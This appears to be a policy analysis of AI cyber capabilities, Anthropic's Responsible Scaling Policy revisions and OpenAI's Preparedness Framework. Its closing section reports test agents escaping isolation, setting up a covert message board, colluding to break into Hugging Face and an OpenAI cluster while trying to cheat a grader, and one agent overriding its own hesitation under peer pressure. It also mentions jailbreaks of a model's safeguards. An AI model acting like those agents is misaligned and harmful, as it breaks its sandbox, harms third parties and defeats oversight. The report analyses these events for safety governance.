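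The models also raised many false alarms. A reader named Chase Brower gave GPT-OSS-20b the corrected version of the FreeBSD code, and the model still reported a vulnerability. AISLE then ran the same check on seven of the models and added the results to its post. The models wrongly flagged the corrected code in 13 of 19 runs, and only GPT-OSS-120b was right about both the vulnerable and corrected versions every time.

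Even a low rate of false alarms causes trouble in a large program. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 files out of 35,000 contain a serious flaw, and that a scanner catches two thirds of these but also wrongly flags 1 percent of the harmless files. It will report about 7 real flaws and 350 false alarms, so a reviewer will read roughly 50 reports for each real flaw. The corrected code in AISLE's test closely resembled code with a real flaw, so the models would probably raise fewer false alarms on ordinary files, but they would need to raise far fewer to be practical for scanning a large program.

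The most serious objection when deciding whether to restrict Mythos is that recognising a flaw is easier than building an exploit. AISLE asked the models to describe how an attack on FreeBSD might work, and they gave plausible outlines. None came up with Mythos Preview's solution to the hardest part, and nobody ran the alternatives they proposed. Fort himself suggests that models like Mythos may differ from the rest at this step. But a weaker model could get further with help. Carlini and colleagues mention that an outside company got Opus 4.6 to exploit the same FreeBSD flaw with human guidance.

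Anthropic also had an interest in the dispute, since a model too dangerous to release is good publicity. The Decoder cites a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic was holding the model back until it had enough computing capacity to serve customers. A shortage of capacity could have been a further reason for the restriction even if the security concern was real.

### The follow-up with a full scanner

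AISLE answered some of these objections with a second experiment. Fort's *System Over Model* describes a deliberately simple scanner that goes through an entire program one file at a time. A cheap model writes a short briefing on what the file does, then uses it to look for vulnerabilities. It reviews each suspected flaw sceptically over several rounds, searching the rest of the program for evidence. A final request determines whether to keep the finding. The scanner can't run code, and the model doesn't choose where to look next.

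AISLE first tried the scanner on two versions of the FreeBSD file, one with the flaw and one with it fixed. Three of the models had also taken part in the earlier test, so comparing their results in the two tests shows what the scanner changed.

| Model | Found the flaw: code cut out | Found the flaw: scanner | No false alarm after correction: code cut out | No false alarm after correction: scanner |
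|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20b | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

The scanner removed the smallest model's false alarms about this flaw, but two of the three models now missed it in some runs. Across all six models in the second experiment, the scanner found the flaw in 13 of 18 runs and raised no false alarm about it in 17 of 18 runs on the corrected code. Three runs per model are too few for a precise rate, and AISLE counted only alarms about this flaw, not other mistakes in the same file.

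Next AISLE scanned the whole FreeBSD kernel, the core of that operating system. The kernel has about 35,000 files and 7.5 million lines of code. The scan used GPT-5.4-nano, then the smallest model OpenAI offered, and took ten hours. The model reviewed its own findings and kept hundreds, many of them wrong. AISLE's staff examined the 30 to 40 with the highest confidence scores, with help from AI coding assistants. Several were real, and FreeBSD's maintainers had confirmed some of them by the time Fort wrote. One was a memory error that had been in the code for about 26 years, though FreeBSD had not yet decided how serious it was. AISLE spent less than $100 in total on this scan, a similar one of OpenBSD and all the tests on individual flaws.

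This largely answers the objection about isolated code, at least for simpler flaws, because the small model found new ones without anyone telling it where to look. It only partly answers the objection about false alarms. The scanner removed most of them, but people and probably stronger models had to deal with the rest, and nobody knows whether the showcased flaw would have made the top 40 in a full scan. AISLE did not repeat the test on the subtler OpenBSD flaw. Fort says the scanner would probably miss most of the 15 flaws that AISLE's commercial system found in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. The scanner did not attempt to build exploits, so the objection about exploits remains unanswered.

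AISLE's commercial system does better than this simple scanner. Axios' mid-2026 article *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* reports that AISLE found 6 of 18 newly disclosed flaws in curl, a common tool for transferring data, while Mythos Preview found one. The system combines commercial models with open ones that AISLE has trained further on its own security expertise. One program is a small sample, and many other tools and people had already searched curl for flaws.

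### Which steps needed the strongest model

A capability threshold for cyberattacks could cover any step from choosing where to look to carrying out the attack. In AISLE's experiments, the scaffold handled the choice of where to look by having a cheap model read every file. The model still had to recognise the flaw, and small models could recognise simple flaws but only erratically recognised subtle ones. Sorting real flaws from false alarms took a scaffold, a model and human reviewers. Building exploits was the only step at which Mythos Preview clearly outperformed the models available to the public in April 2026.

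A threshold for finding flaws would therefore be very hard to apply to single models. GPT-5.4-nano could not reliably format its output as instructed and would be an unlikely candidate for any safety restriction, yet with a scanner of about 1,700 lines of ordinary code, it found unknown bugs in a major operating system. A threshold low enough to catch it would cover nearly every model on the market, including those that defenders use most. The ability the scanner added came mainly from many copies of one model reading separate files, not from an unusual combination of specialists that a tester might overlook, so an evaluator could have found it by testing the model with a good scanner.

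A threshold for building exploits fits the evidence better. The difference between 2 successes and 181 is so large that a test could easily separate the two models, and restricting Mythos Preview did withhold that ability for a while. But cheap scanning makes attackers less dependent on the restricted model. An attacker who already had a list of promising flaws would need it only to build the exploits, so brief or stolen access would be more useful to them than to someone starting from nothing.

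Restricting Mythos Preview therefore did little to stop people from finding simpler flaws, because much cheaper models could already find them with suitable software. The restriction's value in limiting exploits depended on how soon another developer released a comparable model.

### How long the restriction could last

That happened within months. In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, which anyone can download. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, tested it for Anthropic and found that it could build complete exploits on its own. Simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated tests but did not work on Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but Epoch AI reached a similar view of what the model could do. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026),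 in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, report that GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six releases of Firefox for about $1,000 each. The model worked from fixes that Firefox's developer had published but not yet sent to users, which strongly hinted at where the flaws were. It still had to build the exploits, the ability Anthropic had most wanted to hold back.

In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* placed GLM-5.3 where the leading closed models had stood six to seven months earlier on Epoch's index of cyber ability. Counting back from August gives January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so GLM-5.3 was probably still somewhat weaker than Mythos overall. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gave a slightly shorter lag of four to seven months for the open-weight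 models then available, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Epoch and AISI used different tests and models, so their estimates agree about as well as one could expect.

*Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) argued in June that progress in open models had already made the restriction pointless. Uren is right that withholding one model cannot keep an ability scarce for long, but the delay was useful while it lasted. Fasano and colleagues report that Glasswing's partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. This protected people only to the extent that developers fixed the vulnerabilities before comparable models spread, and finding flaws had become much faster than fixing them.

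Attackers were using AI before they had a model equal to Mythos. In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, describes how attackers combined software that security professionals had built for authorised testing with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", which sell access to developers' models without permission. These systems searched faster and more thoroughly than people without such tools, learned immediately from failed attempts and cost little to run on a large scale.

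The NCSC's report shows models and tools being used together outside the laboratory, but it is weaker evidence that combining them creates new dangerous abilities. The attackers exploited familiar weaknesses, such as forgotten access keys, and the systems were noisy enough to detect easily. Ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency saw. The harm came from attackers doing known things more cheaply and more often, which a threshold based on the hardest task a model can complete would not measure.

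The best closed models have kept improving. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, the NCSC told organisations on 1 December to reassess their risks after two models solved the hardest hacking exercise AISI had built. Developers therefore still have something to gain from restricting their strongest models. If the lag stays near its present length, each restriction should give defenders roughly four to seven more months, and less for any step that a weaker model can do with a good scaffold.

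## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic published nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between September 2023 and July 2026, the longest public record of a company applying capability thresholds to models that improve gradually. In that time, it changed how it decides when to examine a model, what it compares the model with and, for one threshold, what it measures. That threshold now depends on how fast AI is progressing. In November 2026, Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold, although it did not think its newest model had.

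### When version 2.2 required a full assessment

The 2023 policy called for evaluations every three months and a sixfold buffer between current models and a dangerous level. In a review of the first year, Anthropic reported that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late, had run some tests without basic techniques for drawing out a model's ability, and had not designed the tests in one domain to establish the buffer. It judged the resulting risk minimal. The three-month schedule had also made staff spend time running evaluations that they could have spent improving them. Version 2.0, from October 2024, therefore lengthened the interval to six months. It also dropped the fixed buffer, because Anthropic did not think the science of evaluation could support a precise figure.

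Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which took effect in May 2025, kept this approach. A preliminary assessment determined whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last model to undergo a comprehensive assessment. Either of two conditions was enough:

- The model's results on automated tests in risk-relevant domains had improved by the equivalent of at least four times the effective compute.
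- Six months' worth of fine-tuning and "other capability elicitation methods", such as better prompts and scaffolds, had accumulated.

A fourfold gain meant the new model did as well as the baseline model would have with four times as much training compute. Anthropic could not convert fine-tuning and scaffolds into an equivalent amount of compute, so it measured them in calendar time. A model that met neither condition needed no further testing, although the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, could still order a full assessment.

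The baseline was the last fully assessed model, not the previous release, so a series of 1.3-fold improvements could delay an assessment but not avoid it. The weapons threshold had its own fixed baseline. Evaluators compared what an attacker could do with the model to what the same attacker could have done with the online resources of 2023. Help already available from newer models therefore could not make the next model look harmless.

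Models could still improve a good deal between assessments. In a footnote to version 2.2, Anthropic estimates that from 2018 to 2024 the compute used to train leading models grew 4.2-fold a year, while better algorithms contributed a 2.8-fold gain and improvements after training a 3-fold gain. Multiplied together, these give a rough total of 35-fold a year, or sixfold in six months. Compute and algorithms alone would produce a 3.4-fold gain in six months, so at that pace the six-month limit would arrive shortly before the fourfold trigger. By then, counting improvements after training, the newest model could be about six times ahead of any model Anthropic had fully examined.

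A sixfold gain would have used up the entire buffer in the 2023 policy. Version 2.2 relied on judgement instead. Assessors had to show that a model was unlikely to reach a threshold without surprising advances, and to forecast informally how much it might improve before the next assessment. If they could not show this, Anthropic would act as though the model had crossed the threshold.

### The "zone of ambiguity"

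This last rule came to matter most because Anthropic's models approached thresholds without clearly crossing them. When Anthropic released version 3.0 in February 2026, it wrote that preset capability levels had proved far more ambiguous than it expected. It used the term "zone of ambiguity" for the region around a threshold where tests cannot show whether a model is dangerous.

Anthropic gave the example of its biological weapons threshold, which covers models that could significantly help someone with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a weapon. By early 2026 its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly and easily, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests alone could not support a strong argument that the risk was high. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial to get better evidence, but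 the results were still ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

Gradual improvement prolongs this uncertainty because a developer can spend several model generations between a model that fails the easy tests and one that plainly manages the real task. A sudden jump in ability might close that gap in one generation. During the gradual transition, the most informative test results are always for a model the developer has already replaced.

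Despite the uncertainty, Anthropic added safeguards to its own models in May 2025, when it activated a set of measures called AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. They include classifiers, which are automated filters that block requests and answers about weapons, and stronger security against theft of model weights. Under version 2.2, the company had expected a "substantial period" in which it could not rule out a risk and would add protections anyway. A precautionary rule like this can work even when a test is inconclusive, but the safeguards may turn out to be unnecessary.

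Uncertain results were much less useful for persuading anyone else. Anthropic had hoped that when a model crossed an important threshold, the evidence would move other companies and governments to act, but "we cannot rule it out" is a weak argument for imposing costs on a whole industry. Anthropic gave two further reasons for rewriting the policy. Governments had shifted their attention to competitiveness and growth, and one company might be unable to put in place some of the safeguards planned for more capable models. It cited a report by RAND, a research organisation, which judged that RAND's own highest standard of security for model weights was "currently not possible".

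Version 3.0 kept capability thresholds but changed the measures attached to them. For each threshold, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separately lists what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors and what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic promises only the former. The policy also replaces detailed lists of future safeguards with a recommendation that developers make a "strong argument" that their systems are safe.

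### Judging Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6

Anthropic had the same difficulty with automated research, even though it could watch the relevant work inside the company. Version 2.2 had two thresholds for automated research. A model would reach the lower one, AI R&D-4, if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher, and the higher one, AI R&D-5, if it could dramatically accelerate AI progress. Evaluators could rule out both by showing that a model could not perform a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. A model that could perform them needed closer examination.

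On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that it had determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed AI R&D-4. It had reached the same conclusion about Opus 4.5, but said of both models that confidently ruling out the threshold was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". So, as it had with biology, Anthropic took a precaution without settling the question, publishing a report on the risk that Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work. If the model had crossed the threshold, the policy would have required a similar report explaining how a model with harmful goals could cause damage and what would prevent it.

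Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed AI R&D-4, along with the promise to make a full safety argument at that lower threshold. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, point out that the one remaining research threshold used the old definition of AI R&D-5, which was two years of progress at the 2018 to 2024 rate in a single year.

The timing invites suspicion, since Anthropic dropped a threshold just as it was struggling to show that its models remained below it. But the company had already said publicly that it could not measure that threshold well, and it continued to publish the analysis. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, devotes about sixty pages to the danger of misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers did not intend. However, the analysis now depends less on a specific promise, and its quality is open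 to dispute. The first such report, from February 2026, argued that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* judged that the report did not adequately support that conclusion. In May, METR (2026) said it expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

### Risk reports and a moving baseline

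Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December. Its main instrument is the risk report, a public document that assesses both the danger from the company's models and the safeguards around them. The rules for when Anthropic must examine its models closely differ from the 2025 rules in several ways.

| | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) |
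|---|---|---|
| Full review | After a fourfold gain in effective compute, or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and other improvements | Every three to six months |
| Models covered | The model that met the trigger | All public models, and internal models that pose significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports |
| Extra analysis of one model | At the Responsible Scaling Officer's discretion | When a newly released model is significantly more capable than earlier ones, or an internal model could pose significantly greater risks |
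| Baseline for that extra analysis | None specified | All models whose relevant risks Anthropic has already analysed publicly |

The trigger for the extra analysis has a weakness that was absent from version 2.2. Version 3.4 gives no figure for "significantly", and an earlier analysis counts towards the baseline even if it appeared only in a system card, the document that accompanies a model's release. If Anthropic publishes such an analysis with every release, the baseline rises each time, and a series of small improvements might never trigger the extra analysis.

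The fixed schedule for risk reports limits this problem. Each report must cover every public model, however small its improvement over the previous model, and must estimate the total remaining risk, not just the change since the last report. System cards provide some analysis between risk reports, but Anthropic holds risk reports to a higher standard of thoroughness.

Periodic reports can also reveal problems that have nothing to do with a new model. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the second report disclosed an eleven-month gap in the classifiers for chemical and biological weapons that Anthropic had not noticed earlier. A capability test would not have found the gap, because the model's abilities had not changed. Another improvement is that the reports must cover any internal model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. Such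 a model could affect the company's work long before the public has access to it.

The schedule's main weakness is that it is measured in months, and the amount of progress in a month can change. Anthropic's threshold for automated research directly addresses that change.

### From ninefold to 81-fold

Under version 3.4, Anthropic can meet the research threshold in two ways. Its models might become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five. Or AI progress might accelerate dramatically, for reasons probably related to the automation of AI research.

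The second route requires Anthropic to observe or expect progress at double the rate it would otherwise expect, and at double the fastest rate it has seen over at least three model generations without much help from AI. Automation, rather than more staff or computing power, must plausibly have caused a substantial part of the doubling, and further acceleration must seem likely if the trend continues.

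Progress compounds, so doubling its rate squares a year's growth factor in effective compute rather than doubling it. In the policy's example, compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in an ordinary year, which makes a ninefold gain. Two ordinary years bring 9 × 9, or 81-fold, and doubling the rate fits both into one year. Version 2.2 used the same reasoning with a different starting figure, going from 35-fold to roughly 1,000-fold.

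| Time elapsed | Gain at the ordinary rate | Gain at double the rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.7-fold | 3-fold |
| 6 months | 3-fold | 9-fold |
| 12 months | 9-fold | 81-fold |

The table also shows how acceleration weakens the reporting schedule. Anthropic allows at most six months between reports. At the ordinary rate, models improve threefold in that time. At double the rate, they improve ninefold, and the company would have to report every three months to limit the improvement between reports to threefold.

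A threshold based on the rate of progress can detect changes that a test of one model would miss. Suppose Anthropic's researchers work with several models and hundreds of agents, using tools that improve every week. Evaluators might find that no single model can replace a researcher, even though the whole operation is moving twice as fast as before. The threshold effectively assesses that whole operation, so nobody has to work out which model or upgrade produced the speedup. This accounts for both gradual improvement and combinations of models, at least for research inside one company, but it gives no warning about outsiders who combine models to build a weapon or attack a network.

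The main drawback is delay, because nobody can see a doubled rate of progress in a single week's results. By the time results from several models confirm it, the company has already made much of the extra progress. Including progress that Anthropic *expects* reduces the delay but brings back the subjective forecasts that made the old threshold hard to apply.

Defining acceleration is also difficult. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it meant the rate of progress in AI capabilities, not the productivity of researchers, since researchers who work twice as fast do not necessarily produce twice the progress. In July it considered a harder case, in which AI tools make research much faster but other sources of progress slow down, so the overall rate stays the same. Anthropic decided that this would not meet the threshold, because the trend might continue without accelerating. Research could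 therefore become heavily dependent on AI without meeting the threshold. The threshold is supposed to mark the start of dramatic self-reinforcing improvement, and Anthropic concedes that it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has a similar level for a model whose use in AI development has already made progress substantially faster than its historical rate. The framework gives no figure for "substantially". It also applies the level to a model, whereas the overall pace of progress can be enough to meet Anthropic's threshold.

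### How Anthropic came to declare the threshold met

Anthropic had to apply the new definition almost immediately. In its August risk report, the company concluded that progress had not yet doubled, but SiliconANGLE quotes it as "less confident in this assessment" than before. Its best task-based tests had become so easy that they no longer distinguished between models.

The confidential version was less certain than the public one. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic publicly described the acceleration as "not yet by a factor of 2". In the confidential version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR, which had access to the confidential version, calculated from one of its leading indicators that progress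 was 1.97 times as fast as before. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

METR also did its own study at the company between August and October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the method, which compared how fast Anthropic's scores on an index of many benchmarks had risen since October 2025 with how fast they rose between March 2024 and October 2025. The recent rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models reduced the estimate to 1.4.

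The threshold of two lies well inside these ranges, so measuring outcomes has a zone of ambiguity too. A year of data was enough to suggest that progress had accelerated, but not to show whether its pace had doubled. The choice of baseline adds to the uncertainty, because the policy requires a comparison with a period when AI was not speeding up research. If AI was already doing so in 2024 and 2025, METR's comparison understates the acceleration.

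The cause is even harder to determine. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and tentatively estimated that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. Other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Outsiders can try to reproduce a public model's benchmark score, but they cannot check much of this because the pace of a company's research is visible mainly to the company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

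METR published both documents on 5 November. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and had already warned in its prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. According to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Anthropic amended the prospectus on 10 November to say that it had met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. In the system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic judged that the model itself had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

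As Zinner notes, both statements can be true, since one concerns a model and the other the direction of the company's research. The outcome-based threshold can catch this kind of case, which a single-model threshold would miss. The announcement also came before Anthropic thought any current model had met the threshold, which supports counting expected progress. On METR's figures, though, the acceleration may have begun about a year earlier.

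The policy's wording does not fully reflect the change in what it measures. Some of its strongest requirements apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the research threshold. For example, Anthropic must obtain a full external review when a risk report covers such a model and contains significant redactions. But the policy does not specify which model, if any, becomes highly capable when the company meets the threshold through its expected rate of progress.

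Anthropic plans other measures at the threshold itself, none of which requires it to stop. They are ambitious research into security, comprehensive records of its AI development, systematic tests of its models' behaviour and outside review of its risk reports.

### The promise to pause

Earlier versions of the policy appeared to require Anthropic to stop if its safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic described version 2.2 as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 removed that language. Under version 3.4, Anthropic promises to delay development in two situations. The first is when it has a clear lead over its competitors and its own model is, or will soon be, highly capable. The second is when it has strong evidence that all competitors with highly capable models can make strong arguments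 that the risk is contained, and Anthropic has not yet matched their precautions.

Williams and Freund think this change makes it more likely that Anthropic will deploy models with unacceptable risks. Under the old promise, going ahead without adequate safeguards would have done more damage to the company's reputation, and an actual pause would have been a credible warning to governments. They doubt that a report calling the risk unacceptable while defending deployment would have the same effect. They also worry that other companies, many of which modelled their policies on Anthropic's, will weaken their own promises without adding comparable reports. They object that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

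Anthropic replies that one developer cannot keep the overall risk low alone. If it paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research and influence the field. Any leading developer could make the same argument, which is a reason to be wary of it. Anthropic also acknowledges that this situation has not yet arisen. It gave up a firm promise that it could still have kept, because it anticipated a problem.

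On the other hand, the old promise was weaker than it looked, because a footnote in version 2.2 allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Williams and Freund had never thought a pause likely, and they conclude that openly dropping the commitment is better than keeping one the company would not follow. They first reacted negatively to version 3.0 but became more positive after studying the risk reports and the published safety goals.

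They also describe an argument that a company has a reason not to admit crossing a threshold when doing so leads to very costly safeguards or a pause, and that milder consequences should make it more candid. The November announcement under the new policy is consistent with this, since Anthropic declared the threshold met based on a forecast. But Anthropic may have had other reasons to be candid, because METR had just published its findings and a company selling shares has legal reasons to disclose important risks.

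*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that later that month, on 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a halt to the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Anthropic was therefore willing to hold back products without the old promise, though it can presumably reverse a voluntary decision more easily than a standing commitment. The halt also does not by itself slow research inside the company, which is what the threshold measures.

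Williams and Freund argued that if the real problem is collective action, Anthropic should push harder for regulation. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, has since proposed principles for legislation. Anthropic is also reconsidering whether rules about individual models are enough. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that in its October roadmap, Anthropic treats the speed of research as a separate question from the safeguards on any particular model and promises a policy framework on research speed by mid-January.

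## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and the agent incidents of 2026

OpenAI's main safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, covers individual models, agents that only OpenAI's staff use, and changes in how the company offers an existing model. In July 2026, hundreds of agents taking one of OpenAI's capability tests worked together to break into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Most were copies of a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

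### High and Critical

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (15 April 2025) sets two thresholds in each of three areas. A model reaches High if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It reaches Critical if it creates a meaningful risk of a kind of threat with no ready precedent.

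| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with basic training meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools of 2021 | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process without people when connected to equipment |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or carries out a novel attack given only a general goal |
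| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Fully automates AI research, for example by producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it deploys a High model, and must secure the model while developing it. A Critical model needs safeguards during development even if OpenAI does not plan to release it. In 2025 OpenAI had not yet worked out what those safeguards should be, so the framework required it to halt development of any Critical model until it had.

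The comparisons with 2021 and 2024 stay fixed as models improve, as does Anthropic's 2023 baseline for weapons. The Critical threshold for self-improvement requires progress to become five times as fast, which is much higher than Anthropic's research threshold of a doubling in speed.

### What the framework covers

The framework applies to any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a threshold, unless an earlier safeguards report already covers the risks. OpenAI gives four examples:

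- every frontier model that it plans to release outside the company
- any system of agents that substantially extends what AI can do, including significant agents used only inside OpenAI
- a significant change in how people can use an existing model, such as letting them fine-tune it or download its weights
- incremental updates and distilled models (trained on another model's outputs) with "unexpectedly significant increases in capability"

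Under the general rule, OpenAI compares each deployment with the threshold itself, so a long series of small updates should lead to an assessment once the latest one might be dangerous. The example about incremental updates is weaker because OpenAI does not specify the baseline for an "increase". A footnote adds that a model fine-tuned or distilled from one below High will ordinarily need no extra safety measures unless OpenAI has reason to suspect a significant gain. Staff who applied this guidance to one update at a time could overlook a gain that had built up over several. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders, decides unclear cases.

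The testing rules are demanding for a single model. Testers use the strongest settings, the best available scaffolds and a version of the model that rarely refuses. OpenAI treats the result of any one round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do. A scaffold could include several agents, but the rules don't specifically require a test of many agents together.

Version 2 still appears to be in force, since OpenAI does not seem to have published a successor by early December 2026. In May OpenAI added a companion document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, for its legal duties in California and the European Union. Unlike the Preparedness Framework, it relies on compute thresholds set by law. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it would revise the Preparedness Framework, which Constantin (2026) describes as a rewrite in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face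 breach*. So far the company has changed its practices and described them in separate posts, but it has not replaced the framework's thresholds.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Two accounts of the July incident appeared on 26 August. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) summarises the company's own investigation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports what two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found during six days at OpenAI. They took no payment, but OpenAI set the investigation's scope and could redact information.

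On 7 July OpenAI began running a difficult hacking test called ExploitGym with tens of thousands of agents. Each was supposed to work alone, without internet access. The next evening, one agent found a way to leave messages where other agents could read them. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had used this unauthorised message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers.

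Most of the break-in happened over the weekend of 11 and 12 July. The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained a limited amount of private data and collected credentials for other systems. Not For Private Gain (2026), which campaigns for closer oversight of OpenAI, puts the number of individual actions at more than 17,000 and notes that Hugging Face reported the attack to law enforcement.

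Hugging Face locked the agents out on 13 July and disclosed the attack on 16 July, before anyone at OpenAI had connected it to the test. Other agents had meanwhile turned to OpenAI's own networks, and by 19 July they had administrator access to a research cluster. A security alert that day led OpenAI to the cause, and the company disclosed its involvement on 21 July. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data or services.

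About 95 percent of the agents involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI calls Internal Model 1. The others were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model of comparable scale, running without its usual cybersecurity filters.

No one had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, and they were looking for a way to cheat. OpenAI found that 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answers, but they believed that a grader would also check how they had got them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn more about this grader. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have passed without attacking anyone.

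### Whether the number of agents mattered

Wijk and colleagues conclude that the group reached several milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. One advantage was that agents could take risks for each other. An agent stops running when it submits its answer, so it cannot see what happens during grading. On the board, agents with little budget left agreed to risk their own results so that the others could learn what happens then.

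The agents also divided the work. One coordinator sent hundreds of assignments, and 9 of the 30 agents the investigators sampled at random had received work that traced back to it. After an agent found a first way into Hugging Face's systems, the share of active agents taking part in the attack rose from about 20 percent to more than 90 percent. OpenAI likewise concludes that pooling work and computing power took the agents "well beyond what any individual agent might achieve alone".

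These are judgements about a real event, not results from a controlled experiment like those of Kim and colleagues. No one tested how far a single agent would get with the group's total computing budget. Individual agents also made the main discoveries in the attack. One found working Hugging Face credentials that were publicly exposed online, and another was the first to run code on a server. The board made each discovery immediately available to hundreds of other agents.

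The agents often coordinated poorly. They overwrote each other's work and ignored requests to wait, and one gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a risky plan. The investigators had far too much material to read themselves, so they delegated much of the analysis to other agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. They warn that the analysis agents made mistakes and may have exaggerated how impressive and coordinated the group was.

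Being in a group also changed what individual agents were willing to do. One agent recognised that running code on Hugging Face's systems was unauthorised and paused, but went ahead after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Some agents refused to take part and left the board. The same model could behave very differently depending on what its peers wrote, which testing an agent in isolation would not reveal.

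### What a threshold could have caught

OpenAI's August account does not assign Internal Model 1 a level under the Preparedness Framework. *OpenAI: Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose 'High' Risk* (Coulton, 2025) reported that the company was already treating new models as potentially High in December 2025, so it had probably treated Internal Model 1 the same way. The model closest to Critical was Astra, an upcoming model that had no part in the attack. OpenAI announced on 7 August that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra.

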